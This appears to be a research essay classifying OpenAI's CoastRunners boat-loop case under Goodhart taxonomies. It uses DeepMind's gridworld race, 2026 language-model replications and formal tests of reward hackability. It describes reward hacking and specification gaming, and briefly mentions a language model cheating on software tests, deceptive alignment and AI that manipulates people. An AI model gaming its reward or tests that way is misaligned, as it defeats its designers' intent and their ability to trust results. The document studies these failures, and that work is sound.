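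Causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark an agent's decisions and reward, apply more directly to an agent in a game. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes them as a way to work out what an agent already has an incentive to do. In the basic version with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Steering leads to score through progress or through circling, so the boat could have an incentive to do either, and the point values determine which scores more. If Amodei was right about the points, no arrow runs from finishing to score, so the boat had no incentive to finish. It had an incentive to make progress only while that was the best way to hit targets.

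### Whether the boat can be both

Manheim and Garrabrant write that their types often occur together, and that mistakes about causes can come from a change of regime. The same mistake, they note, leads to an extremal effect under selection and a causal one under intervention. Their scheme therefore allows the loop to be both, extremal if the optimizer is described as selecting and causal if it is described as intervening.

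The extremal label identifies which scores to distrust, those above 20 on the toy course, and the causal label explains why: circling is a second way to get hits, and it takes time away from progress. Mateusz sorts the causes of Goodhart problems into structure, function and randomness. On a natural reading of those terms, someone who overlooked the arrow from circling to hits made a mistake about structure, while someone who knew about that arrow but thought circling scored less than racing made a mistake about function.

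I would not give the labels equal weight, however, if the question is what went wrong with OpenAI's use of the score.

OpenAI had the goal and selected a policy by its score, so the failure is extremal under Manheim and Garrabrant's rule. The causal label describes what the agent did, but the agent never had the goal.

The causal graph is still the better guide to fixing the problem. *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises working out the causal structure and checking that the proxy really causes the goal before optimizing it. OpenAI could have done this without any data on human players, by asking whether a boat could hit targets without going round the course. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies a similar check by training reward models to ignore features, such as length, that have no causal influence on the true reward.

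For the boat, the equivalent is a score that circling can't change. Awarding points for each target only once nearly achieves this. But on the toy course, a boat could still race for 85 seconds, collect 17 points, and then leave for the three fresh targets in the lagoon. It would score 20 points without finishing, the same as a perfect race. Awarding no points for the lagoon targets removes the causal arrow from circling to the score. Racing is then the best policy however hard the agent optimizes, and unlike quantilization, this repair needs no sample of human play.

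## Whether the trained agent counts as an adversary

Removing the lagoon targets would fix the score no matter who or what was exploiting it. But if the boat counts as a party with its own goal, its loop may be a case of adversarial Goodhart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* models this type as someone using a proxy U to pursue a goal V, while another party pursues a goal W that competes with V for the same resources. If the other party knows about U, it has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W instead of V. For example, aspiring basketball players might lie about their height to get picked. Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

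Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two situations. In adversarial misalignment, the agent acts independently, knowing what the regulator will select for. Their model gives each side a metric and a goal:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

Suppose that the agent's goal, G_A, and the error in the regulator's metric, X, are each 1 or −1 at random. The agent selects for a high value of its own metric, M_A, which leaves only cases where G_A and X have the same sign. The regulator then selects for a high value of its metric, M_R, which favours cases where X is 1. G_A is also 1 in those cases, so the regulator unwittingly serves the agent's goal.

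In the other situation, the regulator offers an incentive and leaves the optimizing to the agent. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failures cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The formula is

G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

where G_A0 is the agent's goal before the incentive and G_AR its goal afterwards. In a normal cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator hadn't observed or had treated as constant, and changes it (a form of metric manipulation). In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only applies selection pressure, which produces an extremal failure or worsens a regressional one.

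The normal cobra effect fits the boat closely. OpenAI overlooked that the boat could earn points by hitting the same targets repeatedly, just as the officials who offered a bounty on dead cobras overlooked that people could breed them. OpenAI's wording also suggests an adversary, since it wrote that a bad reward function encourages an agent to "subvert its environment". Clark went further in 2025 when he described the boat as willing.

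### What the adversarial label requires

To call the boat an adversary, we have to accept four claims:

1. The agent was a party distinct from OpenAI.
2. It had a goal.
3. Its goal differed from OpenAI's.
4. It exploited the score to serve that goal.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, provide some support for the first three. They use the boat race as an example of a misspecified reward, and compare AI designers to employers who can't write a contract that covers everything. They acknowledge that employees arrive with their own interests, whereas designers set an AI agent's goal, so the AI and its designers should in principle have the same goal. But they argue that once the stated reward differs from what people value, the AI and the humans each pursue their own reward, even at the other's expense. They call such an AI "weakly strategic".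 A "strongly strategic" AI might rewrite its reward function or manipulate people.

By that definition the boat was weakly strategic, but so is any agent that pursues a wrong reward. If being weakly strategic were enough to make an agent an adversary, adversarial Goodhart would cover nearly every case of reward misspecification, and we would learn nothing new about the boat by applying the label.

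### An incentive without a prior goal

The cobra formula assumes that the agent wanted something before the regulator offered the incentive. The boat had no goal before training, so G_A0 is zero and G_AR is the score. The failure can still occur without a prior goal, because someone who cared only about the bounty would breed cobras if that produced more dead cobras than hunting did.

The missing term does affect how the agent responds to a weaker incentive. On the toy course, racing earns 20 points and looping earns 24. Suppose a human player values finishing at 3 units, and someone pays the player k units per point. Racing is then worth 3 + 20k to the player, and looping 24k.

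| Pay per point (k) | Person: racing / looping | Agent with no prior goal: racing / looping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 / 12 | 10 / 12 |
| 1 | 23 / 24 | 20 / 24 |
| 2 | 43 / 48 | 40 / 48 |

The person races if k is below 0.75, but for the agent, looping is the best policy at any positive k. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend weaker incentives in some cases, citing work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. Their example is paying teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding them for test scores, so that they don't neglect what the tests don't measure. This works best if teachers have other reasons to teach well. The agent was trained only on points, so halving them would not have made racing the better policy, though it might have affected how fast the agent learned.

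If OpenAI first trained the agent on examples of human play, the agent already tended to race when its training on the score began. That tendency would have pulled it towards what OpenAI wanted, unlike the cobra breeders' prior interests, which presumably pulled them away from what the authorities wanted.

### Whether the boat had a goal

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count something as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75 percent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Choosing right therefore gets it the cheese 70 percent of the time, and choosing left 30 percent. If someone usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse could learn this, it would start choosing left, which shows that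 it had been choosing right because of the cheese.

We can apply the same test to the toy course by making the targets reappear after 16 seconds instead of 12.5, which makes racing the better policy. The agent should learn to race if OpenAI retrained it, but without retraining the boat would still follow its old policy and probably keep circling. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

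Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, is more generous and argues that reinforcement learning systems are agents in a minimal sense. Butlin's example is a system that learned Atari games from their scores by Q-learning. It estimates the future reward Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s, and adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor and a′ the best next action. This passes credit back to earlier actions. If a boat needs three moves to hit a target worth one point, and γ is 0.9, the last move is worth 1, the one before it 0.9, and the first 0.81, counting only that target.

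Butlin considers these systems agents because they choose actions for the later rewards those actions make possible. OpenAI's boat seems to qualify, since it earned nothing between targets but still steered its way to the next one in time to hit it.

Butlin reaches a different verdict from Kenton and colleagues, but both trace the goals of simple agents to the process that formed them. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent always depends on prior choices, such as where to draw its boundary and which changes count as adapting. The boat adapts if we count steering differently when a target reappears, but not if we view its policy as one fixed rule that maps screens to keystrokes. They also point out that, without a standard for what counts as a meaningful goal, a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.

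They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but some frames are more useful than others for a given purpose. The adversarial label is useful when a second party's interests help explain the failure. It is useful for the cobra breeders because we need to know what breeding cost them and what else they could have earned. For the boat, the scoring rule and the layout of the course already explain why looping scored more points than racing.

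### Whether the score was the boat's goal

The boat may not have been pursuing the score. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin learns to recognize trash and pick it up, and may end up caring about trash rather than reward. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one.

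In the lagoon, hitting targets and scoring points always came together, so we can't tell from the loop which of them the boat was pursuing, if either. OpenAI could have tested this by offering the boat a choice between a target that gives no points and points that require no target. Turner's argument is about policy gradient methods, a family of algorithms, and we don't know whether OpenAI used one.

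Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training also selects for whatever always goes with reward. If the agent gets a reward only for reaching the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly pursue it. These points make it harder to infer an agent's goals from its training, but they don't rule out an agent that seeks reward. In a review of Turner's essay, Järviniemi agrees that reward is not by definition the agent's goal, but thinks reward-seeking behaviour is very likely, citing a language model that cheated on software tests.

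Another commenter suggests a compromise: training searches for a policy with high reward, but the resulting policy need not pursue reward itself. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts Turner's main claims and attributes the pursuit of reward to the systems' developers. On either view, OpenAI was trying to raise the score through training, whether or not the boat itself was pursuing it.

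The claim that the boat exploited the score to serve its own goal is therefore the weakest of the four. In the definition Krakovna and Kumar use, an adversary exploits the proxy U to maximize a different goal W. If the boat was pursuing the score, W and U were the same. If it was pursuing target hits, or had only learned habits, the score just recorded what it was doing. The basketball players lie about their height to get on the team, but the boat had no further goal that a high score would help it reach.

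### Maximizing a score and deceiving its user

In *The Goodhart Game*, John_Maxwell (2019) argues that Goodhart's law involves an AI choosing an input to maximize something, with no adversary looking for inputs that the AI handles badly. This is too broad in general, since it excludes the cobra breeders, but it describes the boat well.

On the toy course with a 16-second wait, an agent that maximizes its score would race and earn 20 points, while an adversary that wanted to pass off an unfinished race as a good one could loop for 18. OpenAI might well accept that score as evidence of a finish, since every ordinary run with at least 16 points did finish. With a 12.5-second wait, both would choose the lagoon, so we couldn't tell them apart by the loop alone. But maximizing the score is enough to explain the loop, and OpenAI reported no sign that the boat was trying to mislead anyone.

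The cobra breeders presumably knew what the bounty was for. The boat had only the screen and its reward, and it couldn't learn from either that OpenAI wanted it to finish. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar contrast between a person hired to move boxes and a robot rewarded only for moving them. The person will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom fill the gap, but the robot has no such background.

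Garrabrant suggests that keeping a proxy secret can help against adversaries that are not superintelligent, as when managers don't tell employees which metrics they use. This wouldn't have worked for the boat, because OpenAI was using the score to train it. OpenAI could have held back a second measure to check the result, such as whether the boat finished the race, but that would have been useful even without an adversary.

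### Taking the training process as the optimizer

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists "faulty reward functions", Amodei and Clark's term, among the names for failures that occur when a single agent optimizes a system. The paper's main subject is failures with several agents. In one example, Enron could plan power plant maintenance to manipulate prices because it knew how the electricity market's optimization worked. Manheim doesn't discuss the boat in detail, but this classification deserves some weight because Manheim also helped define the cobra effects.

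If we treat training as OpenAI's tool, the boat's behavior is a single-agent failure, because no other party responded to OpenAI's choice of score. It is then a case of extremal Goodhart, as long as high scores and finishing the race went together in ordinary play.

We could also treat the training process as the designer and the policy as the agent. Krakovna and Kumar consider this possibility for policies that do their own optimizing, and classify deceptive alignment as the adversarial case. A deceptively aligned policy would serve the training objective only while that helped it pursue another goal later. There is no evidence that the boat did this. It earned the points that training rewarded, so it did not fail by the training process's standard.

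A broader definition of the adversarial type would include the boat. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* considers the adversarial category too broad and tries to divide it by asking how someone with goal V, who must delegate to an agent with goal W, might set the wrong incentive. One way is to choose a reward function whose global maximum is not what the designer wants, and the boat's score fits that description if OpenAI's comparison with normal runs is correct. Manheim replied that all failures with several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. So even if we call the loop a cobra effect, we still have to decide whether it is extremal or causal.

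In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim criticizes his earlier paper with Garrabrant for relying too much on the relation between an agent and a regulator. His revised definition of adversarial misalignment involves an opponent and a victim, where the victim has an incomplete model of how the opponent can influence the system. The opponent selects for cases where the victim's model does badly or that promote the opponent's own goal, as when a chess engine chooses the openings the other player plays worst. OpenAI's model of the game was certainly incomplete, but the boat had no model of OpenAI that it could use to exploit the gaps.

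The same loop could be a normal cobra effect if the player were a person. A player who wants to impress friends with a high score might circle in the lagoon despite knowing that the game is supposed to be a race. The game's makers would be the regulator, and their points would add to a goal the player already had.

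## What could be measured: the gridworld boat race and formal tests

Much of the doubt about how to label the loop comes from gaps in the data OpenAI published. In 2017, DeepMind researchers built a much smaller boat race in which anyone can measure both the reward and the true goal. It is one of the environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each environment has a performance function, a second score that is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers wanted.

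The boat moves around a square track of eight cells with a wall in the middle. The corners are empty, and the four cells between them contain arrows pointing clockwise. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The designers wanted the boat to complete laps as fast as possible, so the hidden score measures net clockwise movement. But the boat can also collect points by stepping on and off a single arrow tile.

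DeepMind trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C (a synchronous version of A3C) and Rainbow (which builds on Q-learning with neural networks). Each trained for 1 million steps from 20 random seeds. The researchers then dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs, leaving 15 per algorithm. The paper plots reward and hidden performance over training, and reports that both algorithms learned to achieve high reward but scored poorly on the hidden measure because they dithered instead of completing the race. Since the worst runs are missing, the results show what agents did when training went fairly well, but give less information about how often it went well.

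### Lapping and stepping back and forth

The code published with *AI Safety Gridworlds* also deducts 1 point per step. In a lap, the agent takes eight steps and enters four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or 0.5 per step. Stepping onto an arrow tile and back off takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, also 0.5 per step. Either way, the agent earns 50 points in an episode.

The code adds 1 to the hidden score for each clockwise move and subtracts 1 for each counterclockwise move or bump into a wall. Lapping therefore scores 100, and stepping back and forth scores 0.

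No policy can earn more than 50 points, because the boat always needs at least one step between two arrow entries. But many routes reach 50. From each arrow tile, the boat can go on or turn back, and either move puts it in a corner with an arrow one clockwise step ahead. An episode contains 50 of these choices, so 2^50 different runs earn the maximum, with hidden scores ranging from 0 to 100. Discounting doesn't favor any of these runs, since the rewards always arrive in the same order, +2 and then −1.

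The reward therefore favoured neither behaviour. A2C and Rainbow may have dithered because dithering is easier to learn. It earns the maximum once an agent has learned the right move in one corner and on one arrow tile, whereas lapping requires the right move in all eight cells.

By OpenAI's account, looping in CoastRunners scored higher than every normal run. In DeepMind's gridworld race, the intended behaviour ties for the maximum reward. This difference matters in Krakovna and Kumar's scheme, where the intended behaviour is only a local maximum under regime change but ties for the maximum under model insufficiency. The two races may therefore belong to different subtypes of extremal Goodhart, and the gridworld agents' back-and-forth movement is weak evidence about what happened in CoastRunners.

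The tie also depends on the exact number of arrows:

| Arrow tiles on the track | Lapping, points per step | Back and forth, points per step | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | Back and forth |
| 4 (DeepMind's version) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | Lapping |

Removing one arrow would make the gridworld much more like CoastRunners. A version in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) is less like CoastRunners. Its safe policy earns a visible reward of 10 and its "hacking" policy earns −5, so an agent that maximized the visible reward would have no reason to choose the hack over lapping.

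### Replications from 2026

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the boat race to language models as a grid of text characters. They told the models which actions were available but not what the task was, and shortened the episodes to 50 steps. They also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward.

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
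|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the race | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the race | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, after training | about 22 | near 0 |
| Highest possible under DeepMind's rules | 25 | 50 |

Çağatan and Zhao put the highest possible visible reward at about 50, but that is the maximum for 100 steps. With the maximum at 25, the trained models come close to it by stepping back and forth, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking comes close by lapping. These results match the code, in which the two strategies tie.

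This casts doubt on Çağatan and Zhao's explanation. They call the result an exploration failure, in which the models settle on the exploit and never sample the "globally optimal" policy of completing laps. Lapping is optimal for the hidden score, but it would have earned a model no more visible reward, so training would not have favored switching to it. They also suggest that the training algorithm gives similar credit to a run that completes most of a lap and to one that exploits a single tile. But the reward function itself scores those runs similarly, however finely the algorithm assigns credit.

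The researchers checked whether the models had simply misunderstood the task. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half the maximum.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) used the same rewards in episodes of up to 200 steps. It trained its ten starting networks on the hidden measure, on the grounds that an agent trained only on the visible reward finds the exploit by itself.

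### Hackability

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* offers a formal test for a proxy. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the proxy reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the true reward. The two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

On the toy course, π is racing and π′ is looping. Racing scores 20 and always finishes, while looping scores 24 and never finishes, so score and finishing are a hackable pair.

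The gridworld rewards are hackable too. A boat that bumps into the wall twice before it starts lapping earns 47 visible points and a hidden score of 96, while one that steps back and forth earns 50 visible points and a hidden score of 0. Comparing stepping back and forth with lapping from the start wouldn't show this, because their visible rewards are equal and the definition requires a strict difference.

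A reward can be hackable even if the policy that scores highest is the right one. On the toy course with the 16-second wait, looping scores only 18 points. A boat that races in 80 percent of its runs and stays at the start in the rest averages 16 points and finishes 80 percent of the time. Looping scores more than this boat but never finishes, so the reward meets the definition of hackable.

Nearly every proxy fails in this way over the set of all policies, because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state:

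J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent does so, discounted for delay. If an agent chooses between two policies at random at the start of a run, its expected reward is therefore the average of the two policies' expected rewards, weighted by the probability of choosing each.

Suppose the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value. Then some policy is best on both and another is worst on both, and an agent can mix these two in any proportion. Any third policy scores the same as one mixture on the proxy and one mixture on the true reward. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them does better than the third policy on one reward and worse on the other, which would make the rewards hackable. Each policy must therefore match the same mixture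 on both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

On the toy course with the 16-second wait, a looping boat scores as much as one that races 90 percent of the time, but finishes only as often as one that never races. A boat halfway between those two, racing 45 percent of the time, scores 9, half as much as the looping boat, but finishes more often.

That proof covers policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember how it landed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* extends the result to policies that depend only on the current state, provided the set includes some policy and all policies with slightly different action probabilities. Even the set of all policies with nearly the best proxy score meets this condition, so excluding low-scoring policies doesn't avoid the result.

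Finite policy sets are less restrictive. The paper originally stated that for any finite set containing two policies that behave differently, and any reward, a second reward exists that is unhackable with respect to the first, but neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so a set containing only racing and looping doesn't qualify. Any score either ranks the two in the same order as finishing does, reverses that order, or gives them the same value. DeepMind's visible reward gives the same value to lapping and to stepping back and forth.

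CoastRunners is surely hackable, but we learn little about the boat from that. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* warns that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, and that its definition is arguably too strict. It suggests ignoring pairs of policies whose true rewards differ only slightly, or weighting pairs by how likely training is to encounter them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't tell from hackability whether the policy an agent ends up with is beneficial or harmful.

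### A rise and then a fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* looks at what happens to the true reward as an agent optimizes the proxy harder. In one of its two methods, the agent maximizes the proxy plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of its choice of action. A large α keeps the agent close to random, and a small one lets it pursue the proxy. The paper defines optimization pressure as λ = e^(−α), and measures the damage by the normalized drop height:

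J₀(π at λ = 1) − max J₀(π at any λ)

J₀ is the true reward, rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The result is zero if the true reward ends at its peak and negative if it ends lower.

The paper explains the fall geometrically, and the toy course illustrates the explanation. A boat that spends p seconds racing and c seconds circling scores 0.2p + 0.24c, and p + c can't exceed 100. The true reward is progress, which equals p. If the boat starts by drifting, with p and c near zero, the steepest way to raise the score is to increase both in the ratio 0.2 to 0.24, so progress rises with the score. At about 45 seconds of racing and 55 of circling, the boat runs out of time. From then on, it can raise its score only by replacing racing with circling, and progress falls from 45 percent to zero.

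With the 16-second wait, circling earns 0.1875 points per second, and the boat runs out of time at about 52 seconds of racing. It then gains points by giving up circling, so progress keeps rising until the boat finishes. The proxy and the goal point in fairly similar directions in both cases, and whether progress falls depends on which way the path turns when it reaches the limit.

The paper's early-stopping rule halts training when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below a threshold that depends on the angle between the two rewards. Given the correct angle on the toy course, the rule stops at the time limit in both cases. This preserves 45 percent progress with the shorter wait, but with the longer wait it leaves the boat 52 percent of the way round when further training would have taken it to the finish. In the paper's experiments, early stopping prevented every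 Goodhart drop but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The gridworld gives a different result. By symmetry, all four corners are equally valuable under the visible reward, so an agent with an entropy bonus is as likely to go on from an arrow tile as to turn back. Over a long run without discounting, its average number of net clockwise moves per 100 steps works out to

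50(1 − 1/x), where x = √((e^(3/α) + 1)/2)

This is 0 for a random boat and about 35 when α = 1, and it approaches 50 as α shrinks, without ever falling. An agent optimized this way ends up completing about six laps per episode, and DeepMind's race shows no Goodhart drop.

Real training may follow another path. An agent could first learn the even mixture and later settle on one tile. Its clockwise movement would then fall from 50 to 0 while its visible reward stayed at the maximum. It could also go straight to one tile, without that drop. The visible reward curve would not distinguish these two cases.

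The drop height is negative even when the true reward falls from the beginning, so an agent that never improved at racing could produce a negative value. The usual account of Goodhart's law requires improvement first, so applying the test properly means looking at the whole curve.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses a related distinction but treats optimization as keeping only the highest scorers. In its weak regime, the correlation between proxy and goal among those high scorers shrinks towards zero, and in its strong regime the correlation becomes negative and the expected value of the goal declines. The ten invented runs on the toy course, four of which go to the lagoon, follow the strong pattern. The share of runs that finish is 30 percent overall and rises to 43 percent among those with at least 16 points, then drops to 20 percent with a cutoff of 20 points and to zero with a cutoff of 21.

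*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general result called Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer gives about the true reward, some proxy will improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A capable enough agent maximizing its proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplied an enormous amount of information. The toy course shows a mild version of this, since a clumsy boat does best by racing and a skilled one by looping. But the result is about how capable the agent is, so it doesn't show that one agent's racing must improve and then get worse during training.

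### Correlation under a reference policy

The test from Laidlaw and colleagues combines a step-by-step correlation under a reference policy with a loss of true reward after optimization. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the loss as

J_r(π*) < J_r(π_ref)

where r is the true reward, π* the policy that is best for the proxy, and π_ref the reference policy.

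In the gridworld, the correlation between visible and hidden rewards depends heavily on the choice of reference. If a boat moves clockwise with probability q at each step, and otherwise bumps into a wall or goes backwards, the correlation over a long run is √((1 − q)/(2 − q)).

| Reference policy | Correlation | Hidden score per 100 steps | Does stepping back and forth (hidden score 0) fall below it? |
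|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering (q = 0.25) | 0.65 | −50 | No |
| Lapping, with one step in ten chosen at random (q = 0.925) | 0.26 | 85 | Yes |
| Perfect lapping (q = 1) | Undefined | 100 | Yes |

The correlation between the visible and hidden rewards is weaker for better drivers, because almost all their moves are clockwise and their hidden reward hardly varies. A perfect driver's hidden reward doesn't vary at all, so the correlation is undefined and the visible reward can't qualify as a proxy. Random steering gives the strongest correlation, but it is such a low standard that an agent stuck on one tile does better.

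The slightly careless driver is the most sensible reference, and compared with it, stepping back and forth is reward hacking. But lapping ties with stepping back and forth for the highest visible reward, and it scores 100 to the driver's 85. So the test gives a definite answer only when we know which of the tied policies the agent learned.

The conclusion about the language models also depends on which model is used as the reference. Çağatan and Zhao report that the Qwen2.5 models performed near the floor before training. A boat near the floor spends its time hitting walls or going backwards, so someone who used an untrained model as the reference would probably conclude that training had raised the hidden score. If they used Qwen3-235B-Thinking instead, they would conclude that the trained models were hacking the reward.

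With human play as the reference, the CoastRunners loop passes both parts of the test if players' scores correlated with their progress and most players got further round the course than the agent. A measured correlation would also have been useful for training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains an agent against the whole set of proxies that correlate strongly enough with the true reward, instead of a single one.

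### The data each test would need

The average score and finishing rate of two policies, such as a competent human racer and the trained agent, would be enough to test for hackability. OpenAI claims that the loop outscored every normal run. If that is right, the agent scores higher while finishing less often, which establishes hackability, and more data would only show the size of the difference.

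Testing for a rise and then a fall would require saved copies of the agent from throughout training. Each copy would have to play several games, with its score and its progress round the course recorded. The record should begin with the untrained agent, or with the agent just after any imitation of human play, because otherwise an early rise could go unmeasured. Several training runs would be needed to tell whether the pattern was typical.

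The correlation test would need recordings of the human players, with score and progress logged about every second, along with each player's finishing time. It would also need the same log for the trained agent's runs.

The most useful number for identifying the subtype would be the highest score of any run that finished the race, because it would show whether looping scored higher than finishing or only matched it. Scores from boats that briefly left the course would then show whether following the track was a local maximum, as Krakovna and Kumar assume.

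## How retellings from 2017 to 2026 changed the case

OpenAI never published the measurements that would settle which label fits, so later writers have had little to work from except the 2016 post and what Amodei and Clark later recalled. Even so, their versions differ, sometimes on facts that determine the label. Amodei made the first addition in 2017, saying that the targets give the boat turbo. DeepMind's gridworld version from the same year changed the payoffs, making racing and exploiting the reward earn equal points.

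Eight later accounts changed the story further. Krakovna and colleagues used the boat to explain specification gaming in 2020, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* opened with it in 2022. In 2025, *Take Goodhart Seriously* called it the canonical illustration, and Clark told the story from memory in a talk published that October. Dharna and colleagues included it in their 2026 collection of anecdotes. The story also appears in Broadview Press's *Case Study*, a teaching sheet for a textbook on value alignment, and in Aibrary's summary of Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. The AI Incident Database lists it as an AI failure in *Incident 65*.

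| Retelling | Facts stated | Label given | Departure from the 2016 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues | The agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks, which made circling the best policy | Specification gaming, caused by misspecification | OpenAI used the game's own score and never computed the best policy |
| *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* | The boat circles, collecting "powerups" | Reward hacking, with Goodhart's law as background | Targets become items that help the boat |
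| Aibrary | Power-ups keep reappearing in a small harbour; the boat crashes, burns and ignores the finish | A gap between instructions and intentions | Targets become power-ups; no figures |
| Broadview Press | An Atari game gives points for floating targets but not for finishing; the agent beats human scores by about 20 percent | Specification gaming, objective misalignment | Adds Atari and the lack of a finishing reward; omits the comparison with normal runs |
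| *Take Goodhart Seriously* | The agent loops endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards | Specification gaming, as a form of Goodhart's law | Targets become checkpoints; the run has no end |
| Clark | The boat drives to the centre of the course and hits one high-score barrel over and over, setting itself on fire | None, beyond "the safety problem" | One barrel replaces three targets; the isolated lagoon disappears; the fire becomes deliberate |
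| AI Incident Database | The agent did not complete the game as intended | Specification; also an AI pursuing its own goals | An in-house experiment becomes a deployed system |
| Dharna and colleagues | An Atari game gives additional points for hitting pylons; most of the 2016 account follows in quotation | Reward hacking, as an example of Goodhart's law | Adds Atari; changes "player" to "agent" in the quotation |

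### What the boat was hitting

OpenAI described targets laid out along the route. Retellings that call them "green blocks" or "pylons" don't change the case, but calling them "checkpoints" does, because racers normally have to pass every checkpoint. If the 20 targets on the toy course were checkpoints, a boat would have to hit all 20 to finish, so the invented players who cut corners and finished with low scores could not exist. The rules would then tie score to finishing in ordinary play, which would remove the main doubt about calling the case Goodhart's law.

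OpenAI's 2016 post doesn't support this. It said that hitting targets earned points, but gave no indication that a boat had to hit them to finish. Checkpoints also usually count only once per lap, and under that rule hitting the same targets again would have earned nothing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* probably uses "checkpoint" loosely, since its argument requires only that a proxy diverged from a goal.

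The word "powerups" is easier to defend, because Amodei's remark about turbo gives it some support. However, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites only the 2016 post and puts the word in quotation marks. If the word is accurate, scoring partly causes winning, because a power-up helps whoever collects it. That would weaken the case for causal Goodhart and favour the extremal label. Aibrary uses the word without quotation marks, but its text is a summary, so it is weak evidence of how Christian described the race.

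What the boat collected makes no difference to the argument in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The paper's first sentence mentions the boat alongside an electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers when it was supposed to produce its own, and universities that rejected their best applicants to look more selective. These examples have very different causes, but the paper uses them all to introduce the question of when it is safe to optimize a proxy. Its definition of hackability compares only the rewards that policies earn.

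Clark's barrel changes the case in the opposite direction from checkpoints and power-ups. On the toy course, a boat takes 12.5 seconds to loop back to the same place, so it could hit a single barrel eight times in a 100-second run. At one point per hit, it would score 8, compared with 20 for racing. The barrel would have to be worth more than 2.5 points for looping to outscore racing, and 3 points to match the 24 that the boat earns from three targets. The fault would then be that one object is worth too many points, an example of what *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* calls misweighting. A human racer might also lose time by making a detour for the barrel, so a high score would be a poorer sign of good racing. Both changes favour plain misspecification over any Goodhart label.

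Clark also placed the barrel at the centre of the course, whereas in 2016 the boat circled in an isolated lagoon. Krakovna and Kumar assumed that following the track is a local maximum, but on the toy course this is true only because the trip to the lagoon takes time. If the barrel is nearby, the boat gains by leaving the track at any moment, and this part of their argument for extremal Goodhart fails. Clark helped write the 2016 post but was recalling a screen recording almost nine years later, so the post is the better evidence where the two accounts conflict.

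### Who designed the reward

Krakovna and colleagues used the boat as their example of bad shaping when they went through the ways a task specification can fail. The game's makers had placed the targets, and OpenAI used the resulting score as the reward. But Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent "was given a shaping reward", which will probably make readers think that OpenAI's researchers designed the points to help it learn. Their example of a badly specified final outcome was a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over instead. The boat is a more awkward example of a designer's mistake than the robot, because the people who wrote the game's scoring rule were not trying to train anything.

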